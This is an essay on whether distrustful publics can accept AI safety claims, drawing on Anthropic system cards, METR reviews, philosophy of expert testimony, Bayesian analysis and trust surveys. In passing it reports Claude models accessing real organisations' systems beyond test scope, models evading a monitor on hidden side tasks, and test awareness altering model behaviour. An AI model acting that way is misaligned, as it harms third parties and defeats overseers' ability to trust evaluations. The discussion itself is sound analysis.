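# Can Low-Trust Publics Accept Expert and Regulator Claims That AI Systems Are Safe?

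## What an AI safety claim asks the public to take on trust

An AI safety claim is a statement by a developer, an auditor or a government body that an AI system's risks are acceptably low for a stated use. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish such claims with their major releases, mostly in long technical documents called system cards. Very few people can check them. Everyone else has to decide whether to trust the claim's assessor, which may be the developer itself, a private auditor, a government agency or an international body. In the United States, the public making that decision trusts health agencies less than it did in 2020. Much of what researchers know about safety claims and distrust comes from medicine rather than AI.

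### A rating of "low"

On 1 September 2026, the American developer Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The accompanying *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) rates the risk that misalignment will lead to catastrophe as "low rather than very low". Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers and users want. The catastrophe Anthropic has in mind is an action that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global disaster.

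Anthropic's risk label had risen over the previous year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026 Anthropic still called the risk very low, but conceded that it was higher than before. In August the company raised the label to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, and added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change reflected a loss of confidence in the evidence more than a measured rise in danger, which few readers would guess from the word "low".

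Anyone who accepts the rating takes at least four things on trust: that the tests were relevant to the danger, that Anthropic ran them honestly, that it reported them fully, and that it judged the results by a sensible threshold.

The relevance of safety tests is hard to establish because nobody can directly test whether a model would cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic instead tests for abilities that a catastrophe would probably require, such as acting without detection. In one such test, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden side tasks unnoticed by a monitoring system 22 percent of the time with extended reasoning off and about 14 percent with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 15 percent in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight. That may well be right, but a lay reader cannot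 judge how 22 percent in a simulation bears on the odds of a disaster. Anthropic itself doubts some tests and plans to drop one that asks models to design DNA that can evade screening at gene-synthesis firms, because a good score may not mean that the design would work in a living cell.

The known failures in safety testing look more like incompetence than dishonesty. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests in-house, though it also uses outside partners. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The search missed a batch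 of transcripts, and staff found the fourth case only while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic published all this, which counts in its favour, but nobody outside the company could have known that its first search was incomplete.

Public safety reports can leave out confidential material and contain errors. Many of the internal measures that Anthropic uses to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research do not appear in the public version of its risk report. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card in June 2026 because it gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the document had "very low". A more consequential gap concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlighted one behavioural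 audit of the next model, Mythos 5.2, in which examination of the model's internals suggested that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. The share for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. cheema complained that Anthropic had hardly estimated whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

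The public also has to trust the thresholds for risk, which developers can set for themselves. Anthropic sets its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and revised two of them in its August report. One of its tests measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and had become too easy to separate strong models. Those reasons are reasonable, but they are the developer's own, given for setting aside an unwelcome score on its own test. Writing about the next release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went further and described such ratings as "a function of vibes", though one that mostly yields good decisions. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed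 that misalignment risk was still low, but objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold of a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research due to AI. Days earlier, METR had estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3.

### Three forms of assurance

A safety evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, used as evidence for or against a safety claim. Developers publish most of these evaluations in system cards. Outsiders run some, often on terms the developer has agreed to. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

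An audit is a structured check of a system or company against stated criteria, by the company itself or by an outsider. People often mistake an outside evaluation for an audit, and METR has tried to prevent this. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, a model from later in September, METR (2026) warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and had not assessed the model's alignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is closer to an audit, because the three METR researchers examined the argument behind the "low" rating. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, called their review relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Simula, a Norwegian research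 centre, produced another kind of review. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, without testing the models.

Regulatory assurance is a public body's statement or decision that a product meets its safety requirements. The two government bodies that come closest to providing this are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models, but their tests are safety evaluations, not licences. Regulatory assurance in the strict sense remains rare for general-purpose models, although the US government began intervening in some releases in 2026.

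A government tester can publish findings that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and has since stopped doing so. Government testers also make mistakes, so a citizen who prefers them to companies still has to accept some risk of error.

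### Trust, and what people mistake for it

Trust is a willingness to rely on an assessor's word without checking it. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would make such trust well placed. Either often exists without the other. A driver may trust a charming mechanic for years while paying for repairs that were never made. Older patients may ask for somebody else when a dentist is newly qualified, even if that dentist is excellent.

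Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide, and people can hold it even when they disagree with the decision. A football supporter may be certain that the referee got a penalty wrong and still accept the referee's right to make the call. Compliance is only behaviour, so a motorist who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it need not trust the council, think the limit sensible or believe anyone has the right to set it.

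Much of the effort around AI goes into raising trust, but showing trustworthiness is harder. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) would reserve the word "trustworthy" for systems whose real-world results outsiders can verify, rather than apply it to any system whose makers follow careful internal procedures. The paper also argues that companies have a reason not to disclose their models' weaknesses. A company that does so gives regulators, litigants and competitors a list of them, yet gains only limited trust because nobody verifies voluntary disclosures. The paper advocates certification, which gives it a reason to stress this problem, but Anthropic's experience supports the point, since its critics could write what they did because the company had published so much.

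Distrust comes in two patterns that call for different remedies. Trust is low when most groups doubt an institution, and divided when one group trusts it and another does not. Suppose two countries each have two parties of equal size, and 40 percent of people in each country trust the safety agency. In the first country, 40 percent of each party trusts it. In the second, 75 percent of one party does and 5 percent of the other. The first agency has to win over most people in both parties, and a better record might do that. In the second country, a reassuring statement from the agency would mostly convince people who already trusted it, and appointing a director whom the distrustful party likes could lose the trust of as many people as it gains. A partisan reversal occurs when control of an agency changes hands and the parties' supporters switch positions on whether to trust it.

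### Why vaccines, and where the comparison breaks

Vaccines are the best-studied case of a public that has to rely on experts to judge safety. A parent in a clinic cannot reanalyse a trial, and a side effect that strikes one person in a hundred thousand is unlikely to show up among a person's friends. So many people are exposed that even a tiny error rate harms some of them. All three conditions also apply to AI models, as does the risk to bystanders. Low vaccination rates endanger people who had no say in them, and a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never used one.

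AI safety claims are less like vaccine claims in how they are tested. Researchers testing a vaccine randomly assign volunteers to the vaccine or a placebo, decide in advance what will count as success, and count who falls ill. Regulators and manufacturers settled on this design decades ago, and someone who distrusts a particular company can still trust the design. AI safety has no equivalent. There are no cases of catastrophic misalignment to count, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rests the "low" rating on a chain of eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of the right threats. Anthropic acknowledges some weak points, including the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes. Medicine has no counterpart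 to this problem, because a vaccine acts on the body the same way inside and outside a trial. Readers of such a report have to weigh an argument as jurors do, but without hearing from the other side.

AI products also change much faster. Three weeks after releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same "low" rating in that model's *System Card* (2026). On 9 November it announced two more models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its third release in ten weeks. Flu vaccine manufacturers change the strain every year but keep a familiar process. Rapid releases reduce the evidence available for each model. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 carried somewhat less weight than the one for Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less. Outside testers may not see the finished product. In November, METR (2026) published observations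 on Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

The third difference is in outside control over testing and release. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, and vaccine makers also pay for and conduct their own trials, but vaccine makers cannot choose the standard of proof alone, keep the data from the regulator or sell the product after a refusal. Monitoring of vaccines also continues after approval. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast the adverse-event surveillance of medicines with the position in the United States, which has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. The European Union's AI Act already imposes reporting duties on the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models, though enforcement is still new. Evidence from vaccines should therefore be a fair guide to how people respond to an assessor they distrust,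 but a poor one to whether that assessor deserves more trust.

### What would count as acceptance

A person can accept a safety claim by believing it, tolerating a decision based on it, or using the product, and can do any one of these without the others. An office worker might use the AI assistant their employer installed without having an opinion on its risk rating. A novelist might believe the rating but refuse to use the product for other reasons. A voter might think the regulator got the rating wrong but still prefer that the regulator decide, rather than the company or a crowd.

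Use is the easiest of these to count, but it is the poorest sign of the others because much of it comes from convenience and pressure at work. Most surveys and message experiments measure belief. Believing that a risk is "low" is a lot to expect from people who cannot check any of the four things that claim rests on. Tolerance is a more plausible goal where trust divides by party, because it requires legitimacy rather than trust. In one respect it also matters more for AI than for vaccines, because a person can decline an injection but cannot opt out of a catastrophe that somebody else's model causes.

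None of the three is worth much if it is unconditional. People who would go on accepting a claim after an assessor had reported a serious failure give the developer no reason to be careful. Acceptance therefore has to include a readiness to withdraw it, and people who will never read a system card need some way to learn when to do so.

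## Theories of when people can reasonably rely on experts they distrust

A person who cannot check a safety claim can still judge whether to believe whoever is making it. Philosophers have described in some detail how a layperson might do this, and psychologists have studied how people actually do it. Most of the philosophers assumed a listener who knows little but is open to persuasion. Listeners are harder to persuade when they think the credentials themselves are corrupt, which they may believe because they see universities, journals and agencies as rewarding people for reaching the approved conclusion.

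### Choosing between experts

The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on an expert as blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that the layperson can still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons. Goldman considered a listener who, much like a juror, hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of their own to judge them by. The listener has five possible sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, third parties' judgements of each expert's competence (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

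A listener usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can see how well the expert answers objections. If one expert answers every point and the other repeatedly fails to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warned against giving much weight to speed and polish, because a well-coached witness has them too. Even someone who thinks credentials are worthless can compare experts' answers, but this requires a debate, which a developer's risk report seldom includes.

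Credentials and head counts are useless to a suspicious listener because, on Goldman's own analysis, a degree is a kind of agreement in which established experts vouch that a newcomer has mastered the methods and beliefs they consider fundamental. If the established experts are corrupt, a thousand degrees from them are no better evidence than one. The suspicion is sometimes reasonable. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, where impressive credentials coexisted with doubtful expertise, and concedes that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to win funding, which outsiders will struggle to detect.

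Suspicious listeners already use evidence about experts' interests, often with good reason. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Figures like these justify giving less weight to a developer's rating of its own model, but they don't help listeners decide whom to believe instead.

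Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of whether to trust experts, but someone who knows nothing about a subject may not be able to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. His solution is that many questions become easy to settle with time. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves, even if they despise astronomers' degrees. Trust can then spread from experts who have proved themselves to the people they train or recommend, so in principle even a discredited profession could regain trust in its credentials.

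Track records are a poor way to judge assessors of catastrophic risk. An assessor who approved ten AI models, none of which caused a catastrophe, has a perfect record, but so would one who approved all ten without examining them. Smaller predictions are more useful, such as how often a safeguard will fail in a model's first three months on sale. If an assessor made many of these predictions and published the misses, even hostile listeners could judge the assessor's accuracy.

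### Judging the speaker's conduct

Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes. On this account, laypeople assess a speaker's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer critics, then check whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the field in question. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and cherry-picked data. People who avoid peer review or keep repeating a refuted claim show that they are unwilling to answer critics.

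Anderson applied the criteria to climate change, using little more than Wikipedia. Of the claimed 31,072 signers of a petition against the scientific consensus, only about 1,400 said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those, it found one active climate researcher. People without scientific training can make checks like this in minutes.

Anderson's tests require some faith in scientific institutions. Every upper level of Anderson's ranking of experts depends on journals, grant-makers, academies or prize committees, which the suspicious listener rejects. Anderson counts a dissenter's failure to publish in peer-reviewed journals against the dissenter, but the listener sees it as censorship. The test of whether someone answers critics works better. In Anderson's example, somebody who denies evolution says that there are no transitional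 fossils, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of them leading to modern whales, and repeats that there are none. Anyone can see that this is no answer. But if a cleverer denier falsely replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, the listener could not rely on this test, because telling a real rebuttal from a fake one takes some of the expertise that the listener lacks.

Anderson accepts that many people who could apply the criteria do not, and cites experiments in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that they were trustworthy experts, as did 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures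 were 51 percent and 86 percent. The second group was evidently willing to accept credentials from people whose conclusions it liked. A blanket belief that credentials are corrupt may therefore be rarer than people's complaints suggest, and much of what they say about corrupt experts may be a reaction to unwelcome conclusions.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms. Specialists still disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, so suspending judgement is reasonable, but the developer will release the model anyway. In the meantime, laypeople have to decide whether to tolerate the developer's decision.

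### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that people who try to rebuild trust usually have the wrong goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she aims instead for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, while parents in Britain and Germany who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine trusted too little and put their own and other people's children at risk. By this standard, a campaign that won public confidence for a careless AI assessor would be a failure.

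O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that audits can give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence for deciding whether to trust them. O'Neill thinks audits often fail at the second because outsiders cannot use the evidence. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, which protects the hospital from liability but gives patients little information. School league tables are easy to read, but only because they treat an A in one subject as equal to an A in any other. AI safety reporting has both problems, since system cards are hard for the public to understand and one-word risk ratings oversimplify.

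O'Neill also makes the bolder claim that decades of increasing auditing and disclosure have coincided with falling trust, which suggests that they are the wrong remedy. But *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), one of her BBC Reith Lectures, argues that polls mostly record a mood of suspicion, since people who say they distrust the police still call them in an emergency. If so, polls showing a fall in trust are weak evidence that auditing and disclosure have failed. Her narrower claim, that an unreadable audit gives outsiders no basis for judgment, doesn't depend on polls.

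O'Neill asks less of the suspicious listener than Goldman or Anderson does. She wants people to be able to trace a specific claim to its source and check it. A sceptic can check some claims without trusting anyone's credentials, such as whether a company published a report by the date it promised. But most safety evidence needs interpreting, and O'Neill admits that openness will do little for trust unless people already trust those who sort and assess the information. She also accepts that no chain of guarantees is complete, since auditors need auditing too, and that people have to trust at some point.

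### What moves trust in practice

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, argues that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic asked college students how good and bad events connected with nuclear power would affect their trust, and the bad events had far more impact. He attributed public conflict over risk to powerful social and technological changes that steadily destroy trust in an unusually participatory democracy, rather than to ignorance or irrationality. If he was right, one serious AI incident could undo the trust built over years of uneventful operation.

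Later researchers found the same asymmetry but questioned what it meant. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad events had the larger effect on trust. Prior beliefs could also explain this result. If most people in a sample already dislike a technology, they will tend to accept bad news that confirms their view and resist good news, so an asymmetry would appear even if bad news were not inherently more influential. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, and found that people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

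These findings make Slovic's rule look more like a tendency that depends on the audience. The tendency may also be partly reasonable. Careful and careless managers both go long periods without an accident, so another month without one is only weak evidence of care, while an accident is strong evidence of carelessness. For an AI regulator facing divided trust, the importance of initial trust is the more useful finding, because people who already trust the regulator may forgive an incident, while others may hardly notice a year without one.

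Timothy Earle, George Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist explain trust differently. They argue that people who cannot judge a hazard manager's performance look instead for signs that the manager shares their values. Kahan's results fit this explanation well, and it is relevant to later experiments on who should deliver health messages. It also helps explain why formal safeguards often fail to restore trust. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth distinguish doubts about whether someone can do a task reliably from doubts about whether that person wants the same things. Rules and contracts address only doubts about reliability. A better test of a model's ability to help build weapons will not reassure a citizen who thinks the regulator cares more about beating China than about safety.

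Shared values are a poor guide to whether an expert is accurate. An honest regulator with unfamiliar politics may be right, and a swindler can easily learn to sound as if he shares his customers' values.

The psychologist Tom Tyler put more weight on procedure. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he argued that people comply with authorities largely because they think the authorities treat them fairly, and less because they have weighed the costs and benefits. This is a theory of legitimacy more than of belief. In *Trust and Governance*, the Australian psychologist Valerie Braithwaite adds a limit. Some distrustful people are resistant, meaning that they object to how an authority behaves, and fair treatment can win them over. Others are dismissive and reject the system itself. Braithwaite (2021) considers trust-building much less certain with the dismissive, who have cut themselves off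 from any sense of obligation.

It is also unclear how well fair procedure works when people have no direct contact with the experts. A driver stopped by the police sees how the officer behaves, but almost nobody will ever meet an AI evaluator. Most people would have to judge whether the process is fair from hearings, published reasons and news reports, and the news reports may be partisan.

### One approval, two conclusions

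People who reason well can draw different conclusions from a regulator's approval if some distrust the regulator more than others. Suppose two groups both start out 50 percent sure that an AI system is safe, and both think the regulator approves 95 percent of safe systems. Group A thinks the regulator also approves 10 percent of unsafe systems. Group B thinks it approves 80 percent of them, perhaps because it believes the industry has captured the regulator.

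The consequences are easiest to see with 200 imaginary systems, half of them safe. On Group A's view, the regulator approves 95 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, so an approved system has a 95 in 105 chance of being safe, or about 90 percent. On Group B's view it approves 95 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones, and the chance is 95 in 175, or about 54 percent. The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

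P(safe | approved) = P(approved | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(approved)

The two groups began in full agreement and are 36 points apart after one approval, though neither has made a mistake. A refusal divides them much less. Group A becomes about 95 percent sure that the system is unsafe, and Group B still becomes about 80 percent sure, because even a lax regulator seldom rejects a safe product.

The two groups disagree only about how often the regulator approves unsafe systems. Nobody can observe that rate directly, but the groups also expect different overall approval rates, about 53 percent for Group A and about 88 percent for Group B. If the regulator refused nearly half the systems it reviewed, Group B would have a reason to reconsider. If it had never refused one, that would tend to confirm Group B's view. This test works only if a fair share of the systems are unsafe, because if nearly all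 are safe, both groups expect the regulator to approve nearly all of them.

Suppose a second assessor also tests the system independently. Group B thinks that this assessor, like the regulator, approves 95 percent of safe systems, but that it approves only 10 percent of unsafe ones. Of the 175 systems that Group B expects the regulator to approve, the second assessor would approve about 90 of the 95 safe ones and 8 of the 80 unsafe ones. Group B would therefore be about 92 percent sure that a system with both approvals is safe. The regulator's approval adds little, since the second assessor's approval alone would have made Group B 90 percent sure.

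Trust in the second assessor might also be divided. The table assumes that Group A views the second assessor exactly as Group B views the regulator.

| What happens | Group A's belief that the system is safe | Group B's belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| No decision yet | 50% | 50% |
| The regulator approves | 90% | 54% |
| The regulator refuses | 5% | 20% |
| Both approve, after independent tests | 92% | 92% |
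| The regulator approves and the second assessor refuses | 70% | 6% |
| Both approve, but the second assessor only repeats the regulator's tests | 90% | 54% |

The two groups can end up agreeing without either one changing its mind about either assessor. But when the assessors disagree, the gap between the groups becomes far wider than the regulator alone could have made it.

The gain depends entirely on the second assessor's independence. If the assessor merely repeats the regulator's tests, it passes all 175 systems that the regulator passed, 95 safe and 80 unsafe, and Group B stays at 54 percent. Goldman proved more generally that an expert who is just as likely to follow another's opinion when it is false as when it is true adds no evidence, even if the expert follows it only occasionally. For example, if the second assessor endorses 40 percent of the regulator's approvals at random,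 it passes 38 safe systems and 32 unsafe ones, so the share that is safe is still 54 percent. O'Neill makes the same point about people who check a newspaper story by buying more copies of the same newspaper.

David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can carry information, for example if the copier carefully compared several assessors and chose to follow the most accurate one. The copier in the example here exercises no judgement, so the arithmetic holds. Coady's objection matters more for real assessors, who may have had good reasons for adopting somebody else's methods.

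Most real assessors fall somewhere between independence and copying. If the second assessor shares some of the regulator's data and so passes half of the unsafe systems that the regulator wrongly approved, two approvals bring Group B's confidence that a system is safe to about 69 percent. On Goldman's account, an assessor can also add evidence without running any tests, by hearing another expert's reasons, thinking of objections that the expert missed, and finding that the conclusion survives them. The review of Anthropic's risk argument by three METR researchers is evidence of this kind. Its value to a sceptic depends on whether the sceptic believes the researchers would have said so if the argument had failed.

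### Building distrust into the rules

In the example, Group B comes to believe that the system is safe without thinking any better of the regulator. John Braithwaite (1998), an Australian criminologist, recommended something similar for institutions in general. He valued trust but thought that more of it creates more opportunities to betray it. He therefore proposed institutionalising distrust, by writing rules that assume officials may fail, so that people can safely trust one another in their daily dealings. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, Geoffrey Brennan (2000) quotes an older version of this assumption, David Hume's advice that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave". For AI, this could mean giving a second tester its own access to the models or making the regulator publish its refusals. Several designs for AI oversight rely on independent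 checks of this sort.

The main objection is that constant checking shows people that they are under suspicion, which can itself lower trust. Some of the best evidence for this comes from John Braithwaite's own work with Toni Makkai, which found that Australian nursing homes complied better with standards of care after inspections in which managers felt treated as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators begin with dialogue and trust, and become more punitive if someone abuses that trust. O'Neill describes the opposite approach in British public services, where doctors and teachers spend so much time recording their work that they have less time for patients and pupils. The sociologist Carol Heimer argues in *When Regulation Travels* that elaborate verification regimes can also entrench existing privilege and disadvantage, because regulators end up enforcing whatever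 biases the rules contain.

Ahrens argues in a University of Chicago dissertation that, in a two-party system, distrust can also spread from the checks and balances meant to contain it to relations between citizens. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that good rules cannot replace trust, because the rule of law itself depends on a culture of trust. Distrust and regulation may even reinforce each other. The Club Troppo blog post *Regulation, distrust, morale, intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (2009) quotes a cross-country economic study in which distrust makes people demand more regulation, even from governments they know to be corrupt, and the regulation then discourages the growth of trust.

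The nursing-home evidence concerns people under inspection, so it is of little use for predicting how a public that is only watching will react. A rule that somebody must check an AI regulator's work does not insult citizens who already suspect the regulator. But citizens who trust it may see the second assessor as a risk with little benefit, because in the example a second approval raises Group A's confidence by only 2 points, while a refusal lowers it by 20. Making the check routine probably helps, since a cashier has less reason to resent a manager who counts every till at closing time than one who counts only theirs.

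## Surveys of trust in scientists and health agencies since 2020

People who trust officials and people who distrust them can draw opposite conclusions from the same official statement, and surveys are the main way to measure the size of each group. In the United States, confidence in scientists fell moderately during the COVID-19 pandemic, almost entirely among Republicans, and has changed little since the end of 2021. Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that tracks outbreaks and recommends vaccines, has fallen much further. Republicans lost trust in it first, and many Democrats did after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025.

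### Confidence in scientists

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks a national panel how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 77 percent of the 5,111 adults surveyed in October 2025 had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence. That share had fallen from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, so confidence has recovered only slightly.

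Spring 2020 may be a misleading starting point for measuring changes in trust. *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede and colleagues, 2022) found that Germans' trust in science jumped when the pandemic began, and it cites similar rises in several other countries. This matters less for Pew's series, which was already at 86 percent in January 2019.

Confidence in scientists has fallen much more among Republicans than among Democrats. In October 2025, 90 percent of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 65 percent of Republicans. The Republican share fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 63 percent in December 2021 and has stayed between 61 and 66 percent since. Eight points of that 22-point drop came by November 2020, while Trump was still president, and the other 14 came over the next thirteen months. Among Democrats, only strong confidence changed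 much. The share with "a great deal" of confidence rose from 43 percent in January 2019 to 55 percent in November 2020, then fell back to 44 percent by 2025. Among Republicans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence fell from 27 to 13 percent over the same six years.

In Pew's latest survey, scientists still ranked level with the military and far above business leaders and elected officials in public trust. Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, notes that confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials also fell between 2020 and 2023. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pearson that science is caught up in a general crisis of institutions. That may explain part of the national decline in trust in scientists, but not why the decline was so heavily concentrated in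 one party.

### Collapse or polarisation

The best evidence for a collapse of trust in science concerns strong trust. Pearson reports that the share of people in Britain who trust science "a lot" fell from 63 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in a survey published in April 2026. But 84 percent still had at least some trust, and trust was probably unusually high in 2020. Most of those who changed seem to have moved from strong to qualified trust, which O'Neill would not necessarily count as a mistake. Many people nevertheless read figures like these as a general collapse. Trump cited falling confidence in scientists in a 2025 executive order, and the Vatican's academy of sciences scheduled a meeting on the "crisis of trust in science" for September 2026.

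The philosopher Byron Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that the pandemic sped up a long-term trend in which conservatives trust science less and liberals trust it more, rather than starting a new crisis. Several decades of American survey data support this. Milkoreit and Smith (2024), in *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States*, analysed the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the early 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. Liberals and conservatives began to diverge in the 1990s. Between 2016 and 2022, the estimated chance that a liberal had "a great deal" of confidence rose from 52 to 60 percent, while the chance for a conservative fell from 37 to 30 percent. The liberal figure peaked at 72 percent in 2021, but the survey changed its methods that year because of the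 pandemic, which may partly explain the peak.

Pew's figures fit Hyde's account less well. The share of Democrats with strong confidence was almost the same in 2025 as in January 2019, so on Pew's measure the split that opened during the pandemic came almost entirely from Republicans. The two surveys use different questions, and one groups people by ideology and the other by party, which may explain some of the disagreement. Together, they suggest that both sides' views shifted over thirty years and that most of the change after 2020 was among Republicans.

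Hyde also claims that many liberals now trust science more than it deserves, and that the underlying cause on both sides is a poor understanding of how science works. Hyde concedes there is little evidence for this model. Surveys of trust could not provide much evidence, because they do not measure trustworthiness.

Part of the party gap in trust exists because people who distrust scientists moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, which widens the gap even if nobody changes their mind about scientists. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) examines more than fifty years of data and finds that such movements contribute a great deal to the gap. Religious people, rural residents and people without degrees have long trusted scientists less. In the 1970s Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great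 deal of confidence in the scientific community, and the modern gap grew largely because groups with lower trust moved towards the Republican Party, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary of the research. Such sorting takes decades, so it cannot plausibly explain a drop of 22 points in twenty months.

The gap is also smaller than many people think. Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats believe it is more than twice its actual size. Roughly two-thirds of Republicans still have some trust in scientists.

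### How typical the United States is

Most countries do not share the American pattern. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Respondents answered the same twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness to other views. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.62, and no country's average was low. The United States scored 3.86, slightly above Canada at 3.81, according to a summary in SciComm Bites' *Science on trial*.

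Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and left–right position in 41 of the 68 countries, or between trust and being liberal or conservative in 48. Conservatives and people on the right trusted scientists less in several North American and European countries, but people on the right trusted them more in some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. The researchers suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology itself. Other countries won't necessarily divide over experts as the United States has, but the United States is not unique. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* (Rekker, 2025), a study of ten European countries, found that people's trust in science increasingly depends on their political leaning.

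The 68-country ranking deserves some caution because the survey was online and overrepresented educated people in countries with poor internet access. Statistical checks also failed to confirm that people in different countries used the answer scale in the same way, so small differences, such as the one between the United States and Canada, are close to meaningless. The survey was run only once, so it cannot show whether trust rose or fell.

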